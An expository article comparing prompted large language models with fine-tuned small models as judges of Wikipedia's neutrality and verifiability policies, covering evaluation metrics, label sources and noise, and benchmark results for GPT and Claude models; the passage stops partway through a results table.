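# Large language models and small fine-tuned models as judges of neutrality and verifiability

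## What the neutrality and verifiability policies ask, and two kinds of model that can judge them

Wikipedia is an online encyclopedia that anyone can edit, and its volunteer editors govern it through a few written policies. One of them, neutral point of view (NPOV), requires articles to represent the significant views on a topic fairly and to state no opinion as fact. Another, verifiability, requires that readers can check the content against reliable published sources. Applying either policy to a passage takes judgment, and the editors are far behind. Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues (2026) report in *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* that more than 550,000 English articles had at least one "citation needed" tag in September 2025, while new edits arrive at about six a second.

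Software could take on part of this work. An editorial judge is a model whose verdict on a text leads a person or a program to flag, block, accept or change it. There are two main ways to build one. The newer way is to give a large language model (LLM), a text-generating model with billions of parameters, the written rule and ask whether the passage breaks it. The older way is to train a much smaller model on thousands of past editorial decisions. Choosing between them requires knowing which applies the rules more reliably, how much each costs, and how long each takes to return a verdict.

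The choice matters well beyond Wikipedia. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, a paper from Spotify, gave the newer approach its name and described it as gaining ground across platforms. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March that more advanced AI systems would transform how it enforces its content rules, and Bloomberg, in *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), reported that the tools then in testing ran on LLMs. By June AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to a company figure that Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, passed on. Whether this is going well depends on whom one asks. Meta employees complain that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and Meta replies that in its own tests they make 13 percent fewer mistakes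 than people do; Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relayed both accounts. The Oversight Board, in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), has since asked the public for evidence on how LLM moderation compares with older classifiers and human reviewers. (The Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions.)

### Neutrality: wording and weight

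*Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes NPOV as five instructions. Editors should not state opinions as facts, seriously contested assertions as facts, or facts as opinions. They should also prefer nonjudgmental language and indicate the relative prominence of opposing views.

A sentence that calls someone the best baseball player breaks the neutrality policy because it states an opinion in the encyclopedia's own voice. An editor can repair it by attributing the opinion to a named person who holds it, or by replacing it with something measurable, such as the highest batting average in the major leagues over a stated run of seasons. Writing that some author "believes" the sky is blue also breaks the policy, because it makes an uncontested fact look like a matter of opinion. A judge that simply penalised confident sentences would wrongly rate that wording above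 a plain statement that the sky is blue.

The first four instructions are mostly about wording, while the last is about weight, which means giving each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. An article can fail on weight even if each sentence is acceptable on its own. For example, a well-attributed paragraph on modern flat-Earth belief in the main article on the Earth would break the policy even if it contained no loaded words.

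### Verifiability: needing a source and having the right one

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that a reliable published source exist for everything in an article. It requires inline citations (references attached to specific text) only for quotations, material that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, and contentious material about living or recently deceased people.

Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages*, use two sentences to illustrate when a citation is needed. One, from the article on London, gives the city's gross regional product in 2019 as £503 billion, around a quarter of the UK's GDP. It needs a source because it makes a statistical claim. The other, from the article on the 2009 film *Avatar*, explains that human scientists explore Pandora by controlling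 hybrid bodies. It needs no citation because the source is clearly the film. Both sentences are correct, so whether a sentence needs a citation doesn't depend on whether it is true. Researchers call the task of telling such sentences apart citation-needed detection.

A cited source must directly support the text, which under the policy means that the information is explicitly present in the source. Editors tag a sentence "citation needed" when it lacks a reference and "failed verification" when the reference does not support it.

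Most tests of automated judges cover only wording and the need for a source, which are more practical to test. Ashkinaze and colleagues chose to test biased language partly because a model can assess it without outside information, although a sentence alone doesn't always show whether its assertion is seriously contested. To judge whether an article gives each view due weight, a model would have to know the literature on the topic. To judge whether a citation supports a claim, it would have to read the cited source. Even a perfect score on the usual tests would therefore not show that a model can detect undue weight or unsupportive citations.

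### Why short rules are hard to apply

In Wikipedia's explanatory essay *Likely to be challenged*, which is advice and not policy, "likely" means a greater-than-even chance. On that reading, an editor deciding whether a sentence needs a footnote is predicting how other editors will react to it. The editor cannot tell from the sentence alone, because the reaction depends on who reads the article and what they have disputed before.

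Whether a sentence needs a citation can also depend on the surrounding text and on knowledge of the field, as Baigutanova and colleagues point out. A physician may pass over a claim about a drug as textbook material when other readers find it startling, and the reverse also happens. Citation habits also differ between language editions. In featured articles, which editors have voted into the highest quality class, the typical share of sentences with a citation is between 40 and 57 percent in nine of the ten editions that Baigutanova and colleagues examined. In the German edition it is 23 percent, apparently because German articles often list their literature at the end without tying it to particular sentences. A sentence could therefore count as adequately sourced in one edition and its translation as deficient in another.

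Precedent is even harder to pin down for neutrality. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite Jason Swarts's 2009 study of the Wikipedia entry on "clean coal technology". Over three years the entry contained 39 distinct facts, and editors rewrote those facts 142 times. The editors mostly had the rule they needed and were working out among themselves what it meant for this topic. Drawing on Joseph Reagle, Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that Wikipedians treat neutrality more as a process than as an end result. If so, any single verdict on a passage reflects one moment in an argument that may still be going on.

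In theory, an LLM should still be able to apply NPOV. Wikipedia's editors have documented the policy at length, with tutorials, FAQs and worked examples, and a prompt can include as much of this material as the user wants. Ashkinaze and colleagues chose NPOV for their tests because it is clearly written but much disputed in practice.

### How a prompted LLM reaches a verdict

An LLM gets its general knowledge of language from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a vast quantity of web text. To turn it into a judge, a developer writes a prompt. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the usual arrangement formally. The prompt $q$ joins three pieces of text, the task instruction $I$, the policy $P$ and the content $C$:

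$$q = \operatorname{concat}(I; P; C)$$

The model then assigns a probability to the label "violation" given that prompt, and the system flags the content if the probability passes a threshold $\tau$.

Getting that probability out of a machine that produces text takes a small trick. Baigutanova and colleagues gave their LLMs a sentence, its neighbours, the section title and the language, and asked whether the text required a reference, "yes" or "no". They ran each model twice, once with each answer already placed in the prompt, and read off the log probability that the model assigned to the answer word. Writing these as $\ell_{\text{yes}}$ and $\ell_{\text{no}}$, the score is

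$$p = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{no}}}}$$

If the log probabilities are −0.4 for "yes" and −1.6 for "no", the score is about 0.77, and a threshold of 0.5 would produce a flag. Many tests skip this step and use the word the model writes.

A zero-shot prompt contains no examples, while a few-shot prompt includes a handful of examples with their correct labels. Some newer models also write out a chain of reasoning before giving a verdict. For example, the models described in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) take a policy and a piece of content, then return a conclusion and reasoning that the developer can inspect.

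An major advantage of stating the policy in a prompt is that changing a rule only requires editing a paragraph, without collecting new examples or retraining a model. But as Palla and colleagues point out, the prompt then has to convey the whole policy by itself, whereas a large set of labelled examples makes individual mistakes matter less. LLMs also react to features of a prompt that no human reader would think relevant, such as bullet points in place of paragraphs, capital letters and white space. *Case as Judge* (2026) notes that, in enforcement, a minor rewording of the policy can change the verdict on identical content.

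### How a fine-tuned small model reaches a verdict

The alternative is a small masked model, meaning a BERT-type model with roughly 100 to 600 million parameters. (Baigutanova and colleagues call these small language models, and Quaremba and colleagues call them pretrained language models.) During pretraining, a program hides some of the words in a text, and the model learns to recover them from the words on both sides. The pretrained model produces a good numerical representation of a sentence in its context, but it cannot follow written instructions.

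Fine-tuning trains a model further on labelled examples of the task, so that it can turn that representation into a verdict. Baigutanova and colleagues started from a multilingual DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT that is 40 percent smaller and keeps 97 percent of its language understanding. Each training example was a single string containing the language code, the section title, the sentence, and the sentences before and after it, cut off at 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). Its label recorded whether the sentence had a citation in a featured article. For each batch of 16 examples, the training program compares the model's predictions with the labels and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Three passes through 100,000 sentences make about 18,750 adjustments. The finished model takes a new sentence in the same format and returns a probability, to which the developer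 again applies a threshold.

The text of the policy does not appear anywhere in this procedure. OpenAI makes the same observation about traditional safety classifiers, which have to infer the rule from similarities among the examples that people labelled as violations. This may be an advantage for Wikipedia, since past decisions contain precedents that the written policy leaves out. But a model can also learn accidental patterns in the examples. In the English data that Quaremba and colleagues collected, 39 percent of the sentences needing a citation contain numbers, against 17 percent of the rest, so a model can gain some accuracy from digits alone, even on sentences where the digits have no bearing on whether a citation is needed. A change of policy also requires new labels and another round of training. Still, OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples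 can outperform the company's own policy-reading models.

Both masked and text-generating models can be fine-tuned. Quaremba and colleagues also fine-tune text-generating models of about 8 billion parameters (Llama, Qwen and Aya), which fall between the small masked models and the largest LLMs in size and cost.

### Measuring a judge on 100 sentences

Suppose a judge scores 100 sentences, of which 50 need a source and 50 do not. Test sets with equal numbers of each are called balanced. The figures below are invented.

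| Judge's score | Sentences that need a source | Sentences that need none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 25 | 5 |
| 0.50 to 0.74 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.25 to 0.49 | 7 | 12 |
| 0.00 to 0.24 | 3 | 18 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |

With the threshold at 0.50, the judge flags 60 sentences, 40 of which need a source. It misses 10 others that need one and correctly leaves 30 unflagged.

- **Accuracy** is the share of all verdicts that are right: (40 + 30) / 100, or 70 percent. Guessing would get 50.
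- **Precision** is the share of flags that are right: 40 / 60, or 67 percent.
- **Recall** is the share of true violations that the judge flags: 40 / 50, or 80 percent.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, which here gives 0.73.

F1 needs careful interpretation. If half the sentences in a test set should be flagged, a judge that flagged every sentence would have a precision of 50 percent and a recall of 100 percent. Its F1 would be 0.67, even though it had not distinguished between sentences.

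With the threshold raised to 0.75, the judge flags only 30 sentences, 25 of them correctly, so precision rises to 83 percent and recall drops to 50 percent. Accuracy is still exactly 70 percent. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore give editors very different sets of flags to deal with.

AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, which is why Baigutanova and colleagues use it as their main measure. The curve plots recall against the share of non-violations flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-violation, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The table contains 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of a violation and a non-violation. If two sentences in the same row count as a tie, and a tie counts as half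 a win, the violations get 1,945 wins, for an AUC-ROC of 0.78.

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of real-world items that break the rule. Suppose only 10 sentences in 100 need a source, and the same judge is used with its threshold back at 0.50. It still catches 80 percent of the violations, now 8 sentences, and still wrongly flags 40 percent of the other sentences, now 36. Its precision falls from 67 percent to 18 percent.

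## Getting labels to measure a judge against

The worked example assumed we knew which 50 of the 100 sentences needed a source. Nobody keeps such a list for Wikipedia, where editors simply repair or tag passages, so researchers have to infer labels from those edits or pay people to label passages. Either way, some labels are wrong, and the errors affect the score of every model tested against the labels.

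### Edits that mention neutrality

Wikipedia keeps the past versions of its articles, and an editor can attach a short comment to each change. In *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language* (2013), Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky used these comments to label wording as biased or unbiased. They collected 7,464 articles that had been in a neutrality dispute and kept the small edits whose comment mentioned "POV" or "NPOV". They labeled the wording before each of these edits as biased and the wording after it as unbiased.

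Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, did the same on a much larger scale. The result is the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus, on which Ashkinaze and colleagues later tested their LLMs. To build it, they searched English Wikipedia for revisions between 2004 and 2019 that came with a neutrality-related justification, and found 423,823. They then threw out revisions in which the editor

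- changed more than one sentence,
- changed fewer than four characters, or more than half of the words,
- changed mostly proper nouns,
- corrected spelling or grammar,
- added references or links, or
- changed tables, punctuation and the like.

A program matched each old sentence to its new version by overlap in wording. That left 181,496 pairs, which differ by about four words on average. In 55,503 of them, only one word differs. The corpus also includes 385,639 unedited sentences that appeared next to an edited one.

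The filters remove most edits unrelated to bias. Pryzant and colleagues read 500 pairs themselves and found that only 5.6 percent had nothing to do with bias, such as one in which the editor replaced "the Battle of Bassorah" with "the Battle of the Camel". In most of the rest, the editor had removed loaded wording, as when "pilfered from" became "based on". A quarter of the 500 concerned how certain a claim sounds. But the filters also limit what the corpus can test. They exclude edits that change more than one sentence or add references, so the corpus has no examples of an editor fixing a one-sided article by adding a sourced paragraph on the opposing view.

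The label "biased" is therefore fairly trustworthy for wording, but "neutral" is much less so, because an editor who improves one phrase hasn't necessarily checked the rest of the sentence. In one pair, "Go is the deepest game in the world" became "Go is one of the deepest games in the world", which is still an opinion in the encyclopedia's own voice. A judge that flagged the new version would be marked wrong for a defensible verdict. Ashkinaze and colleagues found a case in which an editor changed the claim that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions to "treats", which sounds more certain. When crowdworkers compared the two versions of single-word edits without knowing which was which, they put the editor's version only about 0.55 points nearer the neutral end of a scale from −2 to 2.

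The unchanged neighbouring sentences offer an alternative supply of "neutral" examples, but silence is weak evidence. The editor may simply have stopped reading.

A lone sentence also lacks the article around it, and some kinds of bias can't be judged without that context. For example, writing that someone "pointed out" a thing implies that the thing is true. Recasens and colleagues show an edit that replaced "pointed out" with "said" in a passage on a September 11 conspiracy theory, and another that put "points out" into a sentence about a writer who called slavery a horrible and cruel practice. The same verb is on the biased side of one pair and the unbiased side of the other because the editors knew from the topic whether reliable sources accept the claim. In other pairs, even a careful reader would struggle to see a violation. One editor objected to the statement that Hotmail accounts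 "were upgraded" to Outlook.com and preferred "were changed". Ashkinaze and colleagues list the missing context among the limits of their own test, along with the fact that each label records one editor's opinion on one day.

Such edits are scarce outside English. Staff at the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, wanted labels for peacock language, Wikipedia's name for wording that promotes its subject without adding information. They searched for reverted edits whose reverter had cited the relevant guideline, and for sentences that editors had marked with a peacock template. *Verify cost of gathering peacock training/evaluation data for top 20 languages* (2025), an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, the developers' task tracker, reports that the first method produced 301 edits in Japanese, 259 in Spanish, 26 in French and 15 in Indonesian. The second produced 11,608 revisions in Portuguese,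 but many repeated the same sentence, and the Portuguese template's name means roughly "biased content", so editors may not have used it with peacock language in mind. The staff judged that four of the 19 languages other than English had enough data for a test.

Part of the problem is that the categories differ between language editions. A Czech editor said that the Czech edition probably has no commonly understood term for peacock words, because they fall under NPOV. Editors of the Romanian edition use the labels for peacock words and "weasel words" (vague attributions such as "some say") more or less interchangeably. A judge trained to find peacock language in English therefore can't be measured against an exactly equivalent label in either edition.

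### Citations in featured articles

Researchers mostly take verifiability labels from featured articles. They assume that editors have checked these articles so carefully that the sentences with citations are exactly the ones that need them. No one has to read the sentences to label them, and a single language can supply hundreds of thousands of labels.

Papers differ on when a sentence counts as having a citation. Baigutanova and colleagues count only a reference attached to the sentence itself. Quaremba and colleagues also count a reference at the end of the paragraph, because editors often let one footnote cover everything before it. The appendix to their paper describes an even broader version, in which a sentence counts as needing no source only if its whole paragraph contains no citation.

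The choice of rule changes the labels greatly. The two groups worked from almost the same English, German and Russian featured articles and extracted similar numbers of sentences. The table shows the share of sentences that each rule labels as needing a source, calculated from the papers' counts.

| Edition | Citation on the sentence itself (Baigutanova and colleagues) | Citation in the paragraph also counts (Quaremba and colleagues) |
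|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 98% |
| Russian | 39% | 96% |
| German | 23% | 69% |

About four in ten English sentences are thus labeled as needing a source in one dataset but not in the other. A model trained on one dataset would therefore learn something different from a model trained on the other, even if both had the same accuracy.

If a paragraph gives a population figure in its second sentence and has a footnote after its fifth, the narrow rule wrongly marks the figure as needing no source. The broad rule labels the figure correctly, but it also marks sentences that nobody would think of sourcing as needing a source, because they share a paragraph with a footnote. The only sentences it marks as needing no source are those from paragraphs without any citation, which in English number just 20,824 out of more than a million. Both English examples of such sentences in the paper are film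 plots, from *Avatar* and *Aliens*, and the topics of the cited and uncited sentences differ more in English than in most of the other languages. A model could probably do well on this English test partly by recognising plot summaries. That would be a real skill, since policy does exempt plot summaries, but editors can easily recognise them without software.

German articles violate the assumption behind both rules. German editors tend to list literature at the end, and they sometimes use a single footnote for a passage of several paragraphs. Quaremba and colleagues describe the section on rivers and other waters in the German article on Augsburg. Its only citation is in the last of six paragraphs and appears to cover all six, but both rules mark every sentence in the first five as needing no source. Extending the rule backwards across paragraphs would correct the labels in this section but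 introduce errors in others, since a final footnote often covers only its own paragraph.

A citation can also support the sentence after it. In a German article on an album called *Useless*, a sentence about a limited 2004 vinyl edition has a footnote, but the next sentence, about a pink 2017 edition, has none. Quaremba and colleagues read the footnote as clearly supporting both sentences. Their broad rule handles this case, unlike the narrow one.

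They also inspected 540 of their examples by hand, 30 in each of 18 languages, and found 90 to 100 percent of the labels correct, depending on the language. They counted a label as correct if the program had applied the labelling rule properly. They did not check whether the sentence really needed a source, which is how German could score 100 percent despite the Augsburg example.

### Coding edits by hand

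The obvious way to get labels is to have people read the material and apply the policy. Hwang and TeBlunthuis (2026) are building such a dataset for English Wikipedia's content policies in *Wiki-Pie*, and their preliminary results show that getting people to agree takes a lot of work.

They look for two things in an edit. An edit *invokes* a policy if the editor refers to it, by link, by template or by a phrase such as "unsourced". It *enacts* a policy if the change clearly makes the article comply better, whatever the editor wrote in the comment. The procedure runs in rounds:

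1. An LLM prompted with the policy sorts edits into likely and unlikely cases, and the researchers draw a sample of 200 across both groups. Without this step most of the sample would have nothing to do with the policy.
2. Three student coders label the 200 edits independently.
3. The researchers calculate how far the coders agree.
4. The team meets, argues over the disagreements and writes what it decides into a shared protocol.
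5. The researchers revise the LLM's prompt to match, adding difficult examples with explanations and some of the article's edit history.
6. The team starts again with step 1, until agreement is high.

Agreement on verifiability reached 0.94 for invocation and 0.92 for enactment after five rounds. Agreement on neutrality was 0.79 for invocation and 0.71 for enactment after four rounds.

The protocols suggest why neutrality lags. The one for enacting verifiability takes the form of a flowchart and consists largely of things a coder can see: whether the edit adds an inline citation, whether it removes unsourced material, whether it improves the details of a reference. The flowchart for neutrality first sorts changes into additions, removals and rewordings. Then, on every branch, the coder has to decide whether the change made the article more neutral. That is the original question again. (The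 coders are also supposed to disregard mere tone and style, which is a hard line to draw in a policy that asks for nonjudgmental language.)

The agreement figures are values of Gwet's AC, which corrects for agreement by luck and equals 1 when coders always agree. It runs much higher than the older Krippendorff's alpha when one answer is rare. Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 edits as enacting a policy and give the same answer on 90 of the 100. With $\pi$ = 0.10 as the share marked, Gwet's AC puts agreement by luck at $2\pi(1-\pi)$ = 0.18, so the coefficient is

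$$\frac{0.90 - 0.18}{1 - 0.18} = 0.88$$

With alpha, chance agreement is about $\pi^2 + (1-\pi)^2$ = 0.82, which gives a score of 0.44 for the same answers. Hwang and TeBlunthuis chose AC for this reason. The choice is fine, but one can't compare their 0.71 with an alpha from another paper and conclude that their coders did better.

The coders' majority vote then served as the standard for evaluating LLMs. The best one tested, Qwen-2.5-72B, an openly available model with 72 billion parameters, reached a macro F1 of 0.90 for invoking verifiability and 0.77 for enacting it. (Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" classes.) The team had repeatedly rewritten the model's prompt as their understanding of the policy changed, so a prompt containing only the policy text might produce considerably lower scores.

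Wiki-Pie labels edits rather than sentences, so the procedure is easier to reuse than the data for testing a judge of passages. An edit that adds two citations and deletes a paragraph gets one label for verifiability, which doesn't identify which sentences were deficient.

The project's results nonetheless suggest that labels collected from comments miss most enforcement of verifiability. In a random sample of 1,000 edits that an LLM classified, about 18 percent enacted verifiability, and only 30 percent of those also invoked it. These rates depend on a classifier with the error rates just given, and nobody has yet reported equivalent rates for neutrality. If editors are similarly unlikely to mention neutrality when they enforce it, a corpus built from comments that mention the policy also misses most of the enforcement, and the cases it includes may lean towards those in which an editor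 expected an argument.

### How well people do

A model's score is hard to interpret without a human score on the same task. The best-known human baseline comes from a test by Recasens and colleagues, in which readers have to pick the one word that an editor changed in a sentence. Crowdworkers were right 37 percent of the time, and the researchers' statistical model was right 34 percent of the time. When Pryzant and colleagues repeated the test with 3,000 crowdworkers and sentences from the newer corpus, the crowdworkers were right 54 percent of the time, and a fine-tuned BERT model beat them by a wide margin.

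The 37 percent supports only limited conclusions. A blind guess would succeed about 4 percent of the time in a sentence of 26 words, the average length among the single-word edits in the later corpus. The test also has only one right answer, even where the sentence has several problems. For example, one sentence in the later corpus is about a term that people have often "misapplied" to those who are "merely" clean-cut. Either word could bother an editor, but a worker who picks the one the editor left scores nothing. The task also starts from a sentence that somebody has already found biased, whereas an editorial judge has to decide whether a sentence is biased in the first place.

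The workers were not Wikipedia editors, either. Even among editors, newcomers tend to do relatively little neutralising. People with less than a month's experience on Wikipedia made 15 percent of the neutralising edits in the corpus, compared with 34 percent of edits generally.

The newer figures measure agreement more than accuracy. Crowdworkers comparing sentences for Pryzant and colleagues reached an alpha of 0.51 on bias, even though they had passed a qualification test that about half of the 30,000 applicants failed. Ashkinaze and colleagues had 147 participants choose the more neutral of two rewrites, and on average 74 percent sided with the majority. With two options, the majority share can't fall below 50 percent, so 74 percent is a weaker consensus than it seems. The Wiki-Pie coders reached agreement of 0.71, with the advantage of weeks of discussion.

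None of these figures measures how often two experienced Wikipedia editors would give the same verdict on the same passage, which would be the most useful number to have. Ashkinaze and colleagues call a panel of editors the ideal baseline but say one may be hard to recruit. Until someone does, nobody knows what neutrality score would count as matching an editor, though it is very unlikely to be 100 percent.

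### What wrong labels do to a score

Let $a$ be a judge's true accuracy and $e$ the share of labels that are wrong. On a yes-or-no question the judge matches the label in two situations: when both are right, and when both are wrong. If the judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the labels' mistakes, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

With $a$ = 0.90 and $e$ = 0.20, the first term is 0.72 and the second is 0.02, so the judge appears to score 0.74, while a perfect judge would score 0.80. A weaker judge with a true accuracy of 0.80 would score 0.68, so label noise shrinks the gap between the two imperfect judges from ten points to six. A judge that guesses scores 0.50 at any level of label noise.

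Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the effect of label noise by randomly relabelling 5.6 percent of their biased examples as neutral, matching the noise estimate, and repeating this 1,000 times. Average accuracy fell only from 0.581 to 0.574. But the drop was small because their models were only slightly better than guessing to begin with. A judge that was right on 90 percent of the biased examples would have lost about two points. The simulation also leaves out the "neutral" rewrites that are still biased, which are probably the larger source of error.

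The formula assumes independent mistakes, an assumption that is likely to fail when fine-tuned models are compared with prompted ones. A fine-tuned model learns from labels made by the same rule as the test labels. If the rule regularly errs in one direction, the model can learn the error and score higher for repeating it. Suppose, in an invented case, that 20 percent of the labels are again wrong. An LLM that applies the policy with a true accuracy of 0.90 on both correctly and incorrectly labelled sentences scores 0.74. A small masked model is also right on 90 percent of the correctly labelled sentences, but it reproduces the wrong label on half of the mislabelled ones. Its measured accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and its true accuracy is also 0.82. The small model therefore scores eight points higher than the LLM, although its true accuracy is eight points lower.

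The size of this effect on Wikipedia data is hard to estimate. It arises when the labels misrepresent what editors think, as they do in the Augsburg article. If "correct" meant only "what editors of this edition do", there would be no such effect, because the judge would be meant to reproduce their habits.

The only way to find out how much label errors affect a judge's measured accuracy is to correct some labels by hand, as Quaremba and colleagues did for ordinary articles. They drew about 100 sentences in each of six languages from randomly chosen articles, half labelled as needing a source and half as not. They ran a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the sentences, then checked every label themselves. In English, the same model's accuracy rose from 62.6 percent on the original labels to 86.9 percent on the corrected ones. It rose because ordinary articles contain many sentences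 that need a citation but lack one, and the labelling rule had marked these as not needing one.

The correction also left the test set badly unbalanced, so it helps to compare the model with a rule that always answers "needs a source". The last column below is derived from the corrected labels.

| Language | Model, original labels | Model, corrected labels | Always answering "needs a source" |
|---|---|---|---|
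| English | 62.6% | 86.9% | 85.9% |
| Italian | 61.0% | 70.0% | 89.0% |
| Ukrainian | 71.4% | 72.4% | 93.9% |
| Romanian | 64.6% | 68.7% | 92.9% |
| Norwegian | 70.0% | 68.0% | 92.0% |
| Azerbaijani | 60.6% | 64.6% | 98.0% |

The English model correctly labels only one more sentence out of 99 than a rule that gives every sentence the same label, and in the other five languages the rule is more accurate by a wide margin. The accuracy figures therefore don't support Quaremba and colleagues' conclusion that their models generalise well to ordinary articles, though the same paper has better evidence for English. The English accuracy and F1 (0.919) fit only one set of counts: the model flagged 74 of the 85 sentences that needed a source and correctly passed 12 of the 14 that did not. The constant rule would have passed none of the 14. This suggests that the English model can tell the two kinds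 of sentence apart, though 14 sentences is a small sample.

By the same arithmetic, the Italian model passed 10 of the 11 sentences that needed no source but flagged only 60 of the 89 that did. In Azerbaijani, only two of the 99 sentences needed no source, which is too few to estimate how often a judge wrongly flags such sentences. Anyone measuring that rate on ordinary articles in a similar edition would have to label several thousand sentences to find about a hundred that need no citation.

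## Judging whether a passage is neutral

Ashkinaze and colleagues ran the first broad test of whether LLMs can apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy. They posted the results in 2024 and published them in 2026, when all three models they tested were out of date. The scores are still a useful baseline for later ones.

The models were GPT-4, the cheaper GPT-3.5, and Mistral-Medium, from the French company Mistral. Each model judged 300 edits from the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus. Half were sentences that an editor later revised for neutrality, and half were editors' revised versions of such sentences. The model had to answer "biased" or "neutral" and give a reason.

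The researchers tried three sets of instructions. The first, minimal set told the model to act like an expert encyclopedia editor but did not explain what neutrality requires. The second quoted the five NPOV instructions. The third contained four rules about wording, the only kind of violation in the corpus: avoid judgmental language, avoid phrasing that hints at how believable a claim is, avoid stereotypes, and attribute opinions to the people who hold them. The researchers tested each set once without examples and once with ten labelled edits on the same broad topic. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

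| Model | Minimal | Minimal, 10 examples | NPOV policy | NPOV policy, 10 examples | Wording rules | Wording rules, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57 | 56 | 53 | 55 | 53 | 57 |
| Mistral-Medium | 57 | 61 | 60 | 57 | 59 | 58 |
| GPT-4 | 59 | 61 | 63 | 59 | 61 | 60 |

Average accuracy was 61 percent for GPT-4, 59 percent for Mistral-Medium and 55 percent for GPT-3.5. Each score in the table has a standard error of just under three points, so GPT-4's 63 percent could easily have been 60 on a different sample of 300 edits. The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between prompts for any model, whether or not the prompt quoted the policy or included the ten examples.

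The paper's abstract gives the best accuracy as 64 percent, a point above anything in the table. That figure comes from a separate experiment with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 first wrote out its reasoning on labelled edits, and a program put 20 of these worked examples into the prompt. The researchers tested the prompt on the 90 edits (30 percent) they had held back, so the 64 percent has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The same method with the five NPOV instructions scored 62 percent. When GPT-4 rewrote its own prompt over several rounds, the best result was 61 percent, and a prompt that asked it to identify the type of bias scored 60 percent. These results are not evidence that reasoning or prompt tuning improved accuracy.

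### Opposite leanings

GPT-3.5 flagged too many neutral edits as biased, while Mistral-Medium missed too many biased ones. GPT-4 made both kinds of mistake about equally often. All three models received the same edits and prompts, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

Accuracy alone does not show how large these leanings were. Without examples, GPT-3.5 called 83 percent of the edits biased. Its accuracy implies that it flagged roughly 87 percent of the biased edits and 79 percent of the neutral ones. With ten examples, it called 59 percent biased, which implies about 65 percent of the biased edits and 53 percent of the neutral ones. The examples made GPT-3.5 flag far fewer edits but hardly improved its ability to tell the two kinds apart, since the gap between the two rates grew only from about 9 points to 12.

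### Reliance on loaded words

Most edits were either easy or hard for the models, with few in between. The easy biased edits usually contained a conspicuous word. One praised a character in a novel for a "brilliant" demonstration and "excellent" characterization, and another called a beach "pristine and unspoiled". The hard ones had no such word, and many human readers would also judge them neutral. One stated that a bill protects Americans against discrimination based on their genetic information, and another said that people can see far across Lake Michigan on a clear day.

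The models' explanations follow the same pattern. Ashkinaze and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict, from the words of an explanation alone, whether the verdict was correct. Its predictions were right 80 percent of the time. Verdicts tended to be correct when the explanation mentioned a highly subjective word, such as "sadly".

The habit fails when the loaded word belongs to somebody else. One sentence in the test reports that an advertisement called Barack Obama a hypocrite for not supporting armed guards in schools. GPT-4 flagged it as "an opinion stated as a fact", although the sentence attributes the opinion to the advertisement. Mistral-Medium made the same mistake with a sentence about Iran's rulers, who had denounced the necktie as a decadent symbol of Western oppression. GPT-3.5 objected to a description of Lehi, a group in British-ruled Palestine, as a Zionist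 paramilitary organization. It proposed deleting "Zionist", which is simply what Lehi was. (GPT-4 got that one right.)

This weakness matters when judging neutrality on Wikipedia, because attribution is one of the neutrality policy's remedies for opinion. An editor who fixes an opinion by naming the person who holds it often leaves the loaded word in place, so a judge that flags sentences because of loaded words will flag the fixed sentence as readily as the original.

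### Three Claude models and four prompts

A more recent paper, *Evaluating LLM-Based Bias Detection on Wikipedia* (Ahamed, Wang and Matthews, 2026), compared three Anthropic models: Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from autumn 2025. Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap line, and Sonnet is the middle one. The test used 400 sentences from the same corpus, 201 labelled "biased" and 199 labelled "neutral".

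They wrote four prompts, each richer than the one before:

1. The first simply asked whether the sentence was biased or neutral.
2. The second told the model to act as an expert Wikipedia editor and listed four rules, nearly the same wording rules that Ashkinaze and colleagues had used.
3. The third explained each rule in a few lines.
4. The fourth added examples of violations with their repairs, such as "scientist" in place of "brilliant scientist".

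The table shows the accuracy of each combination. The number in parentheses is how many of the 400 sentences the model flagged, calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | No policy | Policy | Policy explained | Policy explained, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 58.0% (211) | 56.0% (353) | 56.5% (329) | 60.0% (269) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.0% (121) | 65.0% (241) | 65.5% (213) | 63.5% (235) |
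| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.75% (22) | 67.75% (166) | 69.0% (197) | 67.0% (183) |

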